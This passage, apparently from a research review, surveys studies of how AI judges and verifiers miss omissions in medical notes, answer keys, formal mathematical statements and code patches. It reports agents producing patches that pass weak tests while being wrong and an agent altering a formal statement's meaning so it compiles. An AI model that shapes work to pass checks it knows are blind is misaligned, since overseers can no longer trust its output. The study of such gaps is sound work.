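| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The same model ordered 79% to 94% of the pairs correctly when a fact was added or altered, but only 50% to 63% when one was missing. The design in the last row did best, with a D of 0.69 when the fact was removed completely, 0.61 when a fragment of it remained and 0.53 when a restatement remained. It did slightly better on clinically critical facts, with a D of 0.68, than on peripheral ones, with a D of 0.57.

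Fox and colleagues tried Gemini 3.1 Pro with two of the eight designs, and it did better on single notes. When it scored each note once for support and completeness, it caught 19.9% of the omissions and flagged 2.1% of the clean notes. Gemini always does some reasoning, which may explain part of the improvement. Its D was still much higher for added or altered facts (0.96) than for omitted ones (0.68).

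### More flags without better detection

Telling the judge to look for missing information made it more likely to flag notes in general. Recall rose from about 10% to about 40% (third and fourth rows of the table), but false alarms rose almost as much, and the remaining difference was within the noise once Fox and colleagues combined repeated runs on the same note. Asking for a score lowered both rates.

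Any judge that gives scores can trade recall against false alarms by moving its threshold. That helps only if flawed notes tend to score lower than clean ones, and here the two sets of scores overlapped almost completely. The best scoring design caught 8.3% of the omissions when limited to flagging at most a tenth of the clean notes. Combining eight answers reduces random variation, which raised D slightly, but it can't add information that none of them contains.

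Telling one judge to report omissions did help. The prompt for Composo's production judge states that omissions are not errors. When Fox and colleagues deleted that statement, recall fell slightly, from 16.4% to 13.1%. When they then added an instruction to report clinically significant omissions, recall rose to 25.6%. False alarms stayed at 12.1% in all three versions. The judge's D on omissions was still only 0.56, compared with about 0.89 on added or altered facts.

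They also tried GEPA, a program that rewrites a prompt, tests it on examples and keeps the rewrites that score better. One of its prompts scored 5.2 points of D higher than the original on the 20 consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on 47 new ones. Another reached 23.0% recall on the full set with 21.9% false alarms. This second prompt mattered later because GEPA had included an instruction to list the facts in the transcript and look for each one, which a model cannot do if it has to answer at once.

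### Nothing to point at

When a note contains an invented allergy, the judge can check the sentence about it against the transcript. If the note instead leaves out a real allergy, no sentence in it is wrong, so the judge has to work out from the transcript what belongs in the note and then find what is missing.

Language models struggle to find omissions even when they don't have to judge what matters. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers deleted, and asked them to list the missing ones. A short program could do this perfectly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached an average F1 of 71%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 70%. Both scored above 95% on sequences of numbers, but no model exceeded 40% on code changes.

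Three of the models also did the reverse task, finding lines from Harry Potter inserted into poems and code changes. They scored about 99% on the poems and at least 86% on the code. The inserted lines were out of place, which probably made them easier to spot, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates how much harder it is to find missing lines than added ones.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models draw on information from other positions in a text. A deleted line has no position, so the model has nothing to attend to. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 67% to 83% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40% to 62%.

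This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because markers also show how many lines are missing and where, which would help almost regardless of why verifiers miss omissions. Even with markers, Claude scored only 65% on code changes, so locating the gap can't have been the only difficulty. Verifiers also can't use markers as a remedy, because whoever places them must already know where the gaps are.

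All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so their exact scores are surely out of date. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, a less obvious result that may hold for longer. Fu and colleagues think consecutive deletions are easier because a model that finds the start of a missing passage can then copy out the whole passage. The result matters because a verifier of real work often has to find a single missing item.

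### Reviewing an answer key

Developers increasingly ask language models to write the answer keys and scoring rules for grading other models' answers. If a key leaves out a valid answer, every model that gives that answer loses marks. A common safeguard is to have another model review the key.

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models on lists of words that share a meaning, using WordNet, a large lexical database, as the reference. They added two wrong words to the correct list or deleted two right ones, then asked the models to repair it. The 7-billion-parameter model caught 71% of the added words but only 10% of the deletions, and the 14-billion-parameter model caught 86% of the added words but only 15% of the deletions.

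A 72-billion-parameter version found 38% of the missing words, but on keys that were already correct, it proposed an average of 5.5 additions that weren't in the reference, compared with about 1.1 for the smaller models. Some of these may be synonyms that WordNet lacks. However, a reviewer that suggests many words will sometimes find a missing one by luck.

Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with unambiguous rules, such as "contains a double letter". The reviewer, GPT-5.1, saw all 15 candidate words along with the key. It caught 94% of the extras and 64% of the omissions, but it also proposed removals on 64% of the correct keys and additions on 54%. Subtracting these false-alarm rates leaves 30 percentage points for extras and 9 for omissions, and the second figure isn't clearly different from zero. The subtraction is rather harsh for omissions, because the false-alarm rate counts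 any addition to a correct key, while the catch rate counts only the words that had been deleted. Even without the subtraction, GPT-5.1 missed about a third of the omissions, although it had only 15 words to check.

Repeated reviews of this kind can distort an answer key, because each round tends to remove wrong entries and leave the gaps, making the key stricter but no more complete. Chen and colleagues report a similar pattern in an educational system with 43,227 scored items, where omissions from the answer keys outnumbered wrong inclusions by ten to one. However, a language model made those assessments, and it may also miss certain kinds of error.

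### Every answer right, and one missing

Checking each proposed answer, even perfectly, can't show that the list of answers is complete. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, gives a mathematical example in which the correct solutions were 0 and 2, but the AI system proposed only 2. The verifier substituted 2 into the problem, found that it worked, and passed the answer.

The equation x² = 2x has two solutions, 0 and 2. Substituting 2 gives 4 = 4, which confirms that 2 is a solution but doesn't show that 0 is one too.

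Yin describes this as the difference between correctness and completeness. Let C be the list of proposed answers, and let P(x) mean that x satisfies the problem. Then

correctness: every x in C satisfies P(x)

completeness: every x that satisfies P(x) is in C

Substitution tests whether a given solution works, but not whether other solutions are missing. Testing more points doesn't solve this problem unless the points cover every possibility. When Yin used sampled points to check the answers to 20 problems, the verifier wrongly passed three answers because each had an error at a point it hadn't sampled.

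Chen and colleagues make the same argument about reviewers in general. Suppose a reviewer can always tell whether a given word belongs in the key. Two different sets of correct answers could agree on every word the reviewer checks and differ only on other words. The reviewer would get the same results in both cases, so it couldn't know whether the key was complete.

A verifier can still detect an omission if it has some information about the whole set. If it has the number of solutions to the equation, which is two, it can detect that one is missing without identifying which. If it can calculate the full set, it can also identify the missing solution. Yin's other verifier solved the equation with an algebra program and compared the two sets, which showed that 0 was missing.

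Models can select items more accurately when they write the selection rule as a program than when they apply it themselves. Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to pick out all the words with a given property, such as a double letter, and F1 was 0.26 to 0.48. When the same models wrote the rule as a short program, which was then run, F1 was at least 0.98. Switching on reasoning raised GPT-5.1's F1 for listing the words directly from 0.67 to 0.98.

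An algebra program can't calculate what belongs in a medical note, but the transcript limits the possibilities. A verifier can list the important facts in the transcript and check whether the note includes each one, which replaces the open question of what is missing with a series of yes-or-no questions.

### List the facts, then check each one

Fox and colleagues tried this in two ways. The first is a pipeline of separate model calls. One call lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, so the note's gaps can't influence the list. A second call discards weak or duplicated facts and grades the rest by clinical importance. The pipeline then checks whether each fact is in the note, rechecks any that seem absent, and flags the note if a critical fact is missing.

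The second method is the GEPA prompt mentioned above, but with reasoning allowed. It does the listing and checking in one call and returns a score. Clean notes almost always scored exactly 10, so the researchers flagged anything lower. They used the majority result of three runs.

On the test set, the pipeline caught 24.6% of the omissions with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. The single prompt caught 36.9% with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost ($0.046 a note against $0.45). On critical facts alone, the pipeline caught 39.7% of omissions and the single prompt 58.9%. Both did much better than the original eight judges, but most notes with an omission still passed. The pipeline has the advantage of naming the missing fact, whereas a clinician given only a score of 9 has to reread the whole transcript to find it.

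The list of facts accounts for only part of the improvement. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list but still asked for one overall score, its D on omissions rose only from 0.57 to 0.63. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a separate present-or-absent verdict for each fact, reached 0.79. Letting the ordinary judge reason raised its D to 0.67 without the list and 0.70 with it.

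Even when a verifier checks a note for each fact on a list, averaging the verdicts can hide an omission. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the share. In a held-out subset of notes, flagging those whose share fell below a threshold caught 7.6% of the omissions, while flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%. Both methods used the same verdicts and had a false-alarm rate of 2.1%.

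The pipeline may benefit from resembling the process that built the test, but the method itself also seems to help, since a cruder fact-checking recipe with its own prompts ordered pairs equally well. That recipe was useless on single notes, however. It listed about 62 facts per consultation, including many that no sensible note would contain, and flagged 98.7% of the clean notes. A physician compared the pipeline with the best ordinary judge, blinded, on ten notes where the two disagreed and sided with the pipeline every time, but the physician had also co-written the paper.

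Checking only for listed facts can catch omissions, but it misses invented sentences because they don't remove any listed fact. The pipeline's D on added or altered facts was only 0.66, compared with 0.98 for the single prompt, so the pipeline needs an ordinary judge alongside it.

### The fact that survives somewhere else

Both methods missed almost every omission when a restatement of the omitted content remained in the text. The pipeline caught none of these 57 omissions. The single prompt caught four, or 7%, which is about its false-alarm rate.

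Whether these notes are faulty is debatable, since the fact is still in them. But in 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full collection, the surviving mention was under a different heading. A doctor who looks only at the examination section would miss the finding, though one who reads the whole note would probably see it. The per-fact check correctly reports that the fact is present, because it finds the surviving mention. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, which would turn the problem into one of misplaced information, but they haven't tested this.

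### What happens on real notes

The researchers also ran three of the verifiers on notes from commercial AI scribes. A panel of language models had confirmed an omission in 87 of these notes and found nothing wrong in the other 174.

| Verifier | Recall, test notes | False alarms, test notes | Recall, real notes | False alarms, real notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
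| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Every figure was higher for real notes than for test notes because real notes leave out more. The pipeline marked an average of 2.0 facts as absent from each real note, compared with 1.1 from each test note. Some of the "false alarms" on real notes are therefore probably omissions that the panel missed.

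With a stricter threshold, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the omissions at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%, so it kept its advantage over the ordinary judge. But nobody could have chosen that threshold from the test notes. The pipeline had no adjustable threshold. At its false-alarm rate, it would wrongly flag about 87 of the 388 notes that the panel had cleared, alongside the 45 it flagged correctly. In 34 of those 45, the missing fact it named matched the panel's finding, according to a comparison of the wording.

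### Omissions that verifiers do catch

Verifiers catch some omissions easily. Ghafouri's judges flagged 95% of the runs in which a clinical agent skipped a required laboratory check, Mohammadi's step-checking judge flagged every skipped eligibility check, and AI reviewers often notice missing logic in code. These results would be hard to explain if a missing item simply gave a model nothing to work with.

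When verifiers do catch an omission, it is probably because somebody had already specified what should be there. Mohammadi's judge, for example, mostly missed that the refund policy had not been read until it was instructed to check each step against the written procedure.

Yin found something similar with a simple rule for medical diagnoses. A language model diagnosed fictional patients, and the rule flagged any confident diagnosis if the case lacked the necessary laboratory results. The rule caught all three overconfident diagnoses, including one that a human reviewer had marked as correct, and raised no false alarms. Because there were only three errors and Yin had adjusted the rule beforehand, the result shows only that such a rule can work.

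But verifiers can miss omissions even when the requirement is explicit. In *AbsenceBench*, the original document shows everything the copy should contain, and the models still missed many deletions. GPT-5.1 had the rule and all 15 candidates when it reviewed Chen and colleagues' word lists. Fox and colleagues' ordinary judge improved only slightly when it received the list of facts.

Verifiers seem to catch omissions more easily when they check each requirement separately. A judge can easily check the six steps of a support procedure one at a time, while a single overall score for a consultation can have to cover nearly 40 facts. None of these studies varied the number of requirements while keeping the omission the same, so this remains a guess.

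A verifier may also catch an omission when something visible points to it. Mohammadi's judge flagged every refund made without an eligibility check, even when instructed to assess the reply. The judge could see the refund and look for what justified it. A medical note that omits an allergy contains no such clue, and it would be hard to write a full checklist for something like the cultural context an answer should mention.

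### Do people miss omissions too?

People miss many omissions too, but omissions may not be harder for them to catch than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions, and about the same share of the objective errors.

Their recall is therefore close to that of the two listing methods, but the comparison is loose because Fox and colleagues didn't have people review the notes in their study, and the physicians in the other study worked on different texts without the source document. In a separate study, clinicians who had the source found 50.4% of omissions. Twelve radiologists found 42% to 92% of missing words in reports, which is an easier task because the surrounding sentence can reveal the gap. None of the studies tested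 whether people notice when a fact is missing from one section of a note but appears in another.

### When the gap is in the record

Gaps can also be in the material a verifier checks against, not only in the work it checks. Shah and colleagues tested this with answers that cited replaced internet standards. All four judges in the study, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, caught many fewer faults when they received an official-looking record with half its entries missing. Of the 24 faults whose entries were missing, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 9 instead of 17, and the open-weight Gemma 4 26B caught none instead of 13.

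The result doesn't depend on which entries were missing. Shah and colleagues deleted a second random half of the entries, which shared 12 with the first, and every judge again missed faults it had caught with the full set and caught no new ones. Across the 36 faults affected by either deletion, the catch rate fell by between 31 percentage points for Claude and 81 for Gemini.

With the first incomplete record, the four judges missed 77 faults and made no comment on 75 of them. This may be partly because the reply format gave them no way to report a conflict between the record and the texts. When Shah and colleagues added that option, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 faults, while Gemma used it three times, GPT-5.5 twice and Claude never.

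Three of the judges again caught most of the faults they had started missing when the same line was presented as an unverified note from an automated tagger. GPT-5.5 caught all 24 faults, Gemini 18 and Claude 17. Gemma caught only 2, and only 5 with a warning that the record was incomplete. Most of the false alarms on standards that a newer standard had updated but not replaced also came back, as they had with the warning.

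A judge that trusts an incomplete record may add very little to it. A simple lookup program with the incomplete record would catch only the 24 of 48 faults whose entries survived. Gemini, which had the record and both texts, caught 25, and Gemma caught 23. GPT-5.5 and Claude each caught 33.

It may be better to keep the two sources apart, with a program that looks up the record and a judge that sees only the texts. If either could flag an answer, we can calculate from the published figures that the lookup would catch 24 faults and the judge would add those it caught from the texts among the rest. Together they would catch 47 of the 48 faults with Gemini or GPT-5.5 as the judge, 41 with Claude and 37 with Gemma. The warning did about as well for every judge except Gemma, which caught 29. However, each judge would still raise all the false alarms it raises from the texts alone, which were between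 6 and 9 on the 48 answers citing an updated standard.

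## Do verifiers notice a misread specification?

In ordinary work, a misread specification is hard to study because the same answer may also contain reasoning errors and omissions. Formal mathematics and formally verified software separate these faults. Once a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof, the reasoning is sound and no step is missing, so if the result still isn't what someone wanted, the fault must be in the statement. The checker can't detect this fault because it receives only the formal statement and the proof, not the text they came from or its writer's intent.

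A formal statement is faithful if it means the same as the informal text. Most research on this kind of error tests whether a language model that sees both can tell when their meanings differ.

### Correct solutions to the wrong problem

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. At the end of November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved problem 124 in Lean without human help. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a discussion thread among Lean users, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote that somebody who knew the problem had to confirm first that the formal statement was right.

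Erdős had asked two versions of the question, and Aristotle had solved the easier one. Bloom confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this version in at least one place. He speculated that Erdős may have had the harder version in mind and written it down wrongly in later collections. But he also said that Erdős and his three co-authors may simply have overlooked the easy solution, since they didn't mention it in their original paper. Proof checking can't resolve this, because the dispute is about what Erdős meant.

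Such cases are common. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, attempted the 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open in December 2025. Aletheia's verifier, which reads proofs in ordinary language, passed 212 answers. Mathematicians set aside 12 as ambiguous and graded the other 200. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of those 63 addressed the problem Erdős intended. The other 50 were valid only under an unintended reading, which often made the problem trivial.

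A perfect proof verifier would have removed the 137 flawed answers. Of the 63 that remained, 79% would still have answered the wrong question.

Most of the misreadings came from conventions about technical terms. Bloom's site explains its usage, but Aletheia had not received those explanations and often chose another legitimate meaning. "Convolution", for example, can refer to two ways of combining sequences. Copying errors or omissions, on the site or in Erdős's own writings, had made other problems too easy. Feng, Trinh and colleagues spent longest on the final stage, checking whether the correct solutions were already known and whether they addressed the intended problem.

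### Statements that compile but mean something else

Lean can check a statement only if it compiles, meaning its syntax is valid and its parts fit together. Developers often use compilation as a first test of a model's translation from ordinary mathematics into Lean. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this test overstates success. Eight systems translated 227 statements from university textbooks. A translation passed if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded its faithfulness at 9 or 10 out of 10.

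For every system, more translations compiled than passed, by 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points. The gap was widest for the system with the most passes, an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search for definitions and read the compiler's error messages. Of its translations, 87.2% compiled but only 57.7% passed. Three human reviewers examined the 67 that compiled but failed, and by majority judged 54 wrong and 13 faithful, so the true gap was probably nearer 24 points.

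Compiler error messages caused much of this gap. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges rejected 9 of them. With error messages as its only tool, it produced 203, and the judges rejected 76. An agent can clear an error by changing what the statement means, and the compiler will accept the result.

One of the confirmed errors is in the translation of the textbook's statement that a nonempty set of n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The statement assumes that every matrix in the set has an inverse, but Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, assigns the zero matrix as the "inverse" of any matrix without one. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the Lean version but doesn't contain the identity, so the Lean version is false. GPT-5.2 gave this translation 6 out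 of 10 and Gemini gave it 10. The human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2, so people can miss this kind of error too.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the two judges on translations by Aristotle. Human reviewers graded all of these translations, including the ones that passed. According to the published counts, the judges rejected 4 of the 6 unfaithful translations that compiled and 3 of the 47 faithful ones, though six unfaithful translations are too few to estimate recall reliably.

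With newer models, the judge becomes the weak point. GPT-5.2, as judge, passed 83% of the statements translated by GPT-6 Astra and 83% of those translated by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of those it had translated itself without tools. It rejected 54 of the two newer models' translations that compiled, but Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed these and classed only 4 as translation errors. In one case, GPT-5.2 gave grades of 10 and 2 to essentially identical translations.

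A judge's precision falls when faults are rare, as it did for the support-desk judge. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of faithful statements and accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of a system's statements are unfaithful, 79% of the judge's rejections are correct, but if only 1% are unfaithful, 8% of its rejections are correct. The review covered only rejected translations, so nobody knows how many of the newer models' misreadings GPT-5.2 accepted. The textbooks are public, and both models may have seen them in training.

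Judges do worse on more advanced mathematics. In *MathAtlas*, Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026) tested CriticLean, a model trained to judge faithfulness, on translations of graduate-level material. The 32-billion-parameter version was right 86% of the time on an earlier benchmark but only 75% on graduate-level theorems and other statements. The 14-billion-parameter version fell from 84% to 56%, which is not far above guessing. GPT-5.2 reached 80% with a prompt written for the task.

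### Finding the phrase that went wrong

A verdict on a whole statement doesn't show where the meaning changed. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, therefore built FaithAlign, a set of 460 pairs of informal and Lean statements, each with the relevant context. Four experts spent about eight person-months connecting phrases in the text with the matching Lean code, and made 4,982 such links. A link can also have an empty side, which gives six kinds:

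| What the link contains | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| A phrase and some code | Both mean the same | They mean different things |
| A phrase without matching code | A remark the code doesn't need | A condition missing from the code |
| Code without a matching phrase | A harmless addition | An unsupported restriction |

One example is a statement from a linear algebra textbook about a vector space V, a collection of vectors that one can add together and multiply by numbers. The statement doesn't say whether those numbers are real or complex, but an earlier passage uses the symbol F for either, and the result is meant to hold for both. The Lean version declares V to be a complex vector space, which leaves out the real case, so the link between the earlier passage and this declaration is unfaithful. The link for the book's notation for maps from V to itself is faithful. A corrected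 version replaces the complex numbers with a variable that can stand for either the real or the complex numbers.

The restriction matters because the real case doesn't always follow from the complex one. For example, every linear map from a nonzero finite-dimensional complex space to itself sends some nonzero vector to a multiple of itself, but a quarter-turn of the real plane does not. The faulty version was the official answer in ProofNet, an established benchmark, until other experts rechecked it.

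A model that takes the FaithAlign test has to produce the links and label them. Feng, Mao and colleagues call an unfaithful link a defect, and their main score is the F1 for defects. Each correctly labelled defect earns between 0 and 1 point of credit, depending on how closely the passages the model selected overlap with those the experts selected. Then

precision = credit ÷ defects reported

recall = credit ÷ defects the experts marked

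F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a statement has two defects, and a model reports one of them and cites exactly the same passages as the experts. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. If its passages had overlapped only half with the experts', it would get 0.5 credit for that defect and its F1 would be 0.33.

GPT-6 Astra did best of the eight models tested, with a defect F1 of 47.8%. It found every defect in 34.3% of the faulty statements, but in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. However, its balanced accuracy was 93.1% when reporting any defect counted as judging the statement unfaithful. It usually detected that a statement was faulty, which is enough to reject the statement but not to repair it.

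In statements with exactly two defects, Astra found exactly one 68% of the time. If it found each defect independently, it would find exactly one only 48% of the time. Perhaps the model searches less once it has a reason to reject. Some of the missed defects are due to the scoring, which gives credit for only one defect when a single broad link covers two. But even under a more lenient rule that allows broad links, Astra found all the defects in only 9.8% of statements with two or more.

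Trying again helped less than one might hope. Averaged across the eight models, 64% of the defects went unnoticed in all three attempts.

### Testing a specification on concrete cases

In verified software, the statement at risk is the specification of what the program should do. Verus is a tool that checks whether a program in the language Rust meets a formal specification. The specification defines which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct for each. Let I be the set of all pairs of valid input and correct output under the informal description, and F the set of pairs that the formal specification accepts. A faithful specification satisfies two conditions:

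F ⊆ I: it accepts nothing wrong

I ⊆ F: it rejects nothing right

If the first condition fails, the specification is too weak, and Verus can certify an incorrect program. If the second fails, the specification is too strong, and a correct program may not pass.

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) illustrate misread specifications with a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the first 20 is at position 1, counting from 0. A specification that requires only that the chosen position contain a 20 would also accept position 3. A specification that requires each number to be larger than the one before would reject this valid list.

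One benchmark has 581 tasks from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. AI agents write a specification for each task, and the researchers run it on concrete cases that it should accept or reject. Many cases come from the site's official tests, and others come from "hacks", inputs that contestants devised to break one another's programs. Hacks supply most of the cases that a specification should reject. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 57.8% of the tasks, but it would have passed 76.6% if the researchers had used only cases that a specification should accept.

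One task is to pair up all the whole numbers in a range so that the two numbers in each pair share no factor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that required only that the two numbers not both be even. This specification accepted the pair 3 and 6, so Verus could have certified a program that produced that pair.

The model could often solve a task even when its specification for that task failed. Of the failed specifications, 187 were for tasks where the researchers could also test ordinary code, and the model had written a correct Python program for 153 of these.

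Agarwal and colleagues then asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge each of its own specifications that compiled. The judge received the task description, a few of the official tests and the specification.

| | Right by the tests | Wrong by the tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 310 | 49 | 359 |
| Judge rejects | 26 | 142 | 168 |
| Total | 336 | 191 | 527 |

The judge caught 142 of the 191 wrong specifications (74%) and wrongly rejected 26 of the 336 correct ones (8%). Its screening reduced the share of wrong specifications from 36% to 14%, or 49 of the 359 it accepted. The judge was therefore useful, but those 49 could have led Verus to certify a wrong program or reject a correct one.

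A model that misread a task when it wrote the specification may well misread it again as the judge, and the experiment didn't try a different judge. The experiment also can't show that tests miss fewer errors than judges do, because it counted a specification as wrong only if it failed a test. Some of the 26 apparent false alarms may be real errors that no test exposed.

More tests of the same kind would probably not expose many more errors. The researchers calculated how the scores would change with fewer tests and found that the gains had mostly levelled off by 25 to 50 per category. There could still be misreadings that no existing test covers. The tests work because people who knew the intended meaning had already decided the right answers. If a model wrote the tests from its own misreading, the faulty specification would pass them.

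### Translating the statement back

No such tests exist for most texts. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tried a method that needs no reference answer. They applied it to 227 traffic and wildlife rules from Texas law. A language model translates a rule into logic, translates the logic back into English without access to the original rule, and then translates that English into logic again. A program then checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent.

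A failed test means that at least one of the three translations changed the meaning. The error may not be in the first, since a faithful formal version can fail because of a poor translation back into English. The researchers had a model identify the translation at fault, but its diagnosis depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-5.2 identified the first translation as the source of the error in 84% of the failed traffic rules when told to examine the translations in order, and in 9% when told to consider all three together.

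Even if the two logical versions are equivalent, they may not be faithful to the original rule. Suppose a rule bans overtaking near a hilltop except on one-way roads, and the first translation drops the exception. The English version made from that translation will lack the exception too, as will the second logical version, so the two logical versions will match even though both are wrong. Only the first step uses the original rule, so later steps can't reveal a misreading that happened there and survived the other translations.

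Without repairs, 45% to 67% of the rules passed the equivalence check, depending on the model and the set of laws. When the same model did everything, letting it repair the step it had diagnosed as faulty raised the pass rate to between 79% and 86%. But a repair to the second or third step can make the two versions agree without making the first version more faithful.

Amrollahi and colleagues therefore used a small language model to compare the original rule with the English translation. Across all their experiments, it classified the two as contradictory or unrelated for about 16% of the rules that had passed the equivalence check and 29% of those that had failed. The model is unreliable on legal wording, so these percentages are rough, but passing the check seems to be only modest evidence of faithfulness.

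### When the text leaves the meaning open

A verifier that compares a formal statement with its source also needs the source to have one clear meaning. To test what happens when it doesn't, Feng, Mao and colleagues removed the surrounding text and any stated assumptions from 146 items. The verdict remained clear for 61 items. Each of the other 85 had one reasonable reading that made the Lean statement faithful and another that made it unfaithful. The models could answer that the material didn't settle the question.

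GPT-6 Astra recognised 28.2% of the 85 unsettled cases as unsettled. It called 46.3% unfaithful and 25.5% faithful. No other model did better, and Claude Opus 5 recognised only 2.4%. The scoring is somewhat strict, since a case counts as unfaithful if the model labels even one link unfaithful, however many it labels unsettled. But Astra was also poor at identifying the individual unsettled links, with an F1 of 17.4%.

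One of the 85 is Euclid's theorem that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The Lean version requires at least two equal sides, so it includes equilateral triangles. This matches one common definition of isosceles but not Euclid's, which excludes them. Astra called the Lean version faithful in all three attempts. The difference matters little here because the theorem is also true of equilateral triangles, but in the Erdős problems, choosing the other convention often turned an open question into a trivial one.

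Astra did much better when the material stated one reading or the other, judging both versions correctly for 96.9% of the 85 items. It could apply either reading, but without that context it usually didn't notice that it had chosen one. For 52 items, it judged both versions correctly every time with the context but gave a definite verdict in every attempt without it.

Models don't always make good use of context, though. In the main FaithAlign test, which included context, Astra failed to link up 68.6% of the defects that involved it, even though its overall verdicts were usually right. Context also did little to help models that write formal statements. When Patel and colleagues added nearby textbook passages to the prompt, the share of definitions that the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b translated correctly fell from 16.7% to 15.2%.

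Somebody also has to know which context is missing. The conventions on Bloom's site would probably have prevented many of Aletheia's misreadings, but not the one in problem 75. Aletheia found a correct and nontrivial solution to the problem as the site gave it, and the site had copied it accurately from a paper by Erdős. Feng, Trinh and colleagues learned that Erdős's own wording was flawed only after consulting outside experts. A verifier that compared the site with the paper would not have caught the flaw.

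## What do AI code reviewers miss in patches that pass the tests?

Ordinary software rarely has a formal specification or a set of inputs that contestants designed to break it. A developer who fixes a bug usually adds a few tests for that particular fix. An AI agent's patch (its proposed change to the code) can pass those tests and still be wrong, so some teams have a second model review each patch before accepting it. OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) was an early model trained for this kind of review. Human trainers inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described the bugs, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques from these examples.

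### How a wrong patch passes

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a Python web framework. The task was to make Django pass a database password to another program through an environment variable. Environment variables can hold only text, so the official fix first converts the password to text. The original test tries only the password "secret", which is already text. Agents produced 25 patches that leave out the conversion, and all of them pass this test but fail if the password is a number.

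Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes a given set of tests. A plausible patch may still be incorrect, because tests check only some of what a program should do. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that adding tests can only shrink the set of patches that pass. But failing a new test shows that a patch is wrong only if the test's expected result is right.

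Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had screened for fairness. GPT-5 wrote new tests from the bug description, the official fix and the original tests, then added tests for relevant lines that no test had reached. It also wrote "mutants", subtly wrong variants of the official fix that still passed the original tests. When a mutant also passed the new tests, GPT-5 wrote another test to reject it.

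Covering more lines by itself raised the number of tasks in which at least one previously passing patch failed only from 190 to 198, while the mutants raised it to 251. A test can run a faulty line without checking what the line produces, and the mutants exposed such gaps.

Thirty leading agents had submitted 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, about one in five. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches and classified 47 as wrong logic and 35 as incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others.

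In 53 tasks, some of the new tests were too strict at first because they required some peculiarity of the official fix, and Yu and colleagues corrected them by hand. It can be hard to tell whether a patch that behaves differently from the official fix is wrong. An audit described by Wu and colleagues ran 877 plausible patches and the official fixes on the same generated inputs, and 260 patches behaved differently. The auditors inspected 77 of these, judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and left the other 51 as uncertain.

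### Three reviewers and 90 patches

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) used the stronger tests to measure what AI reviewers catch. They selected 90 Django patches written by AI agents, all of which had passed the original tests. Of these, 55 were wrong and 35 were correct, according to the stronger tests and a later recheck.

Claude Opus 5.5 and two smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers had the bug description and the complete code, and could run commands and write their own tests. They had no internet access and didn't see the official fix or the scoring tests. Their instructions were to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters.

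| Model | Effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 |
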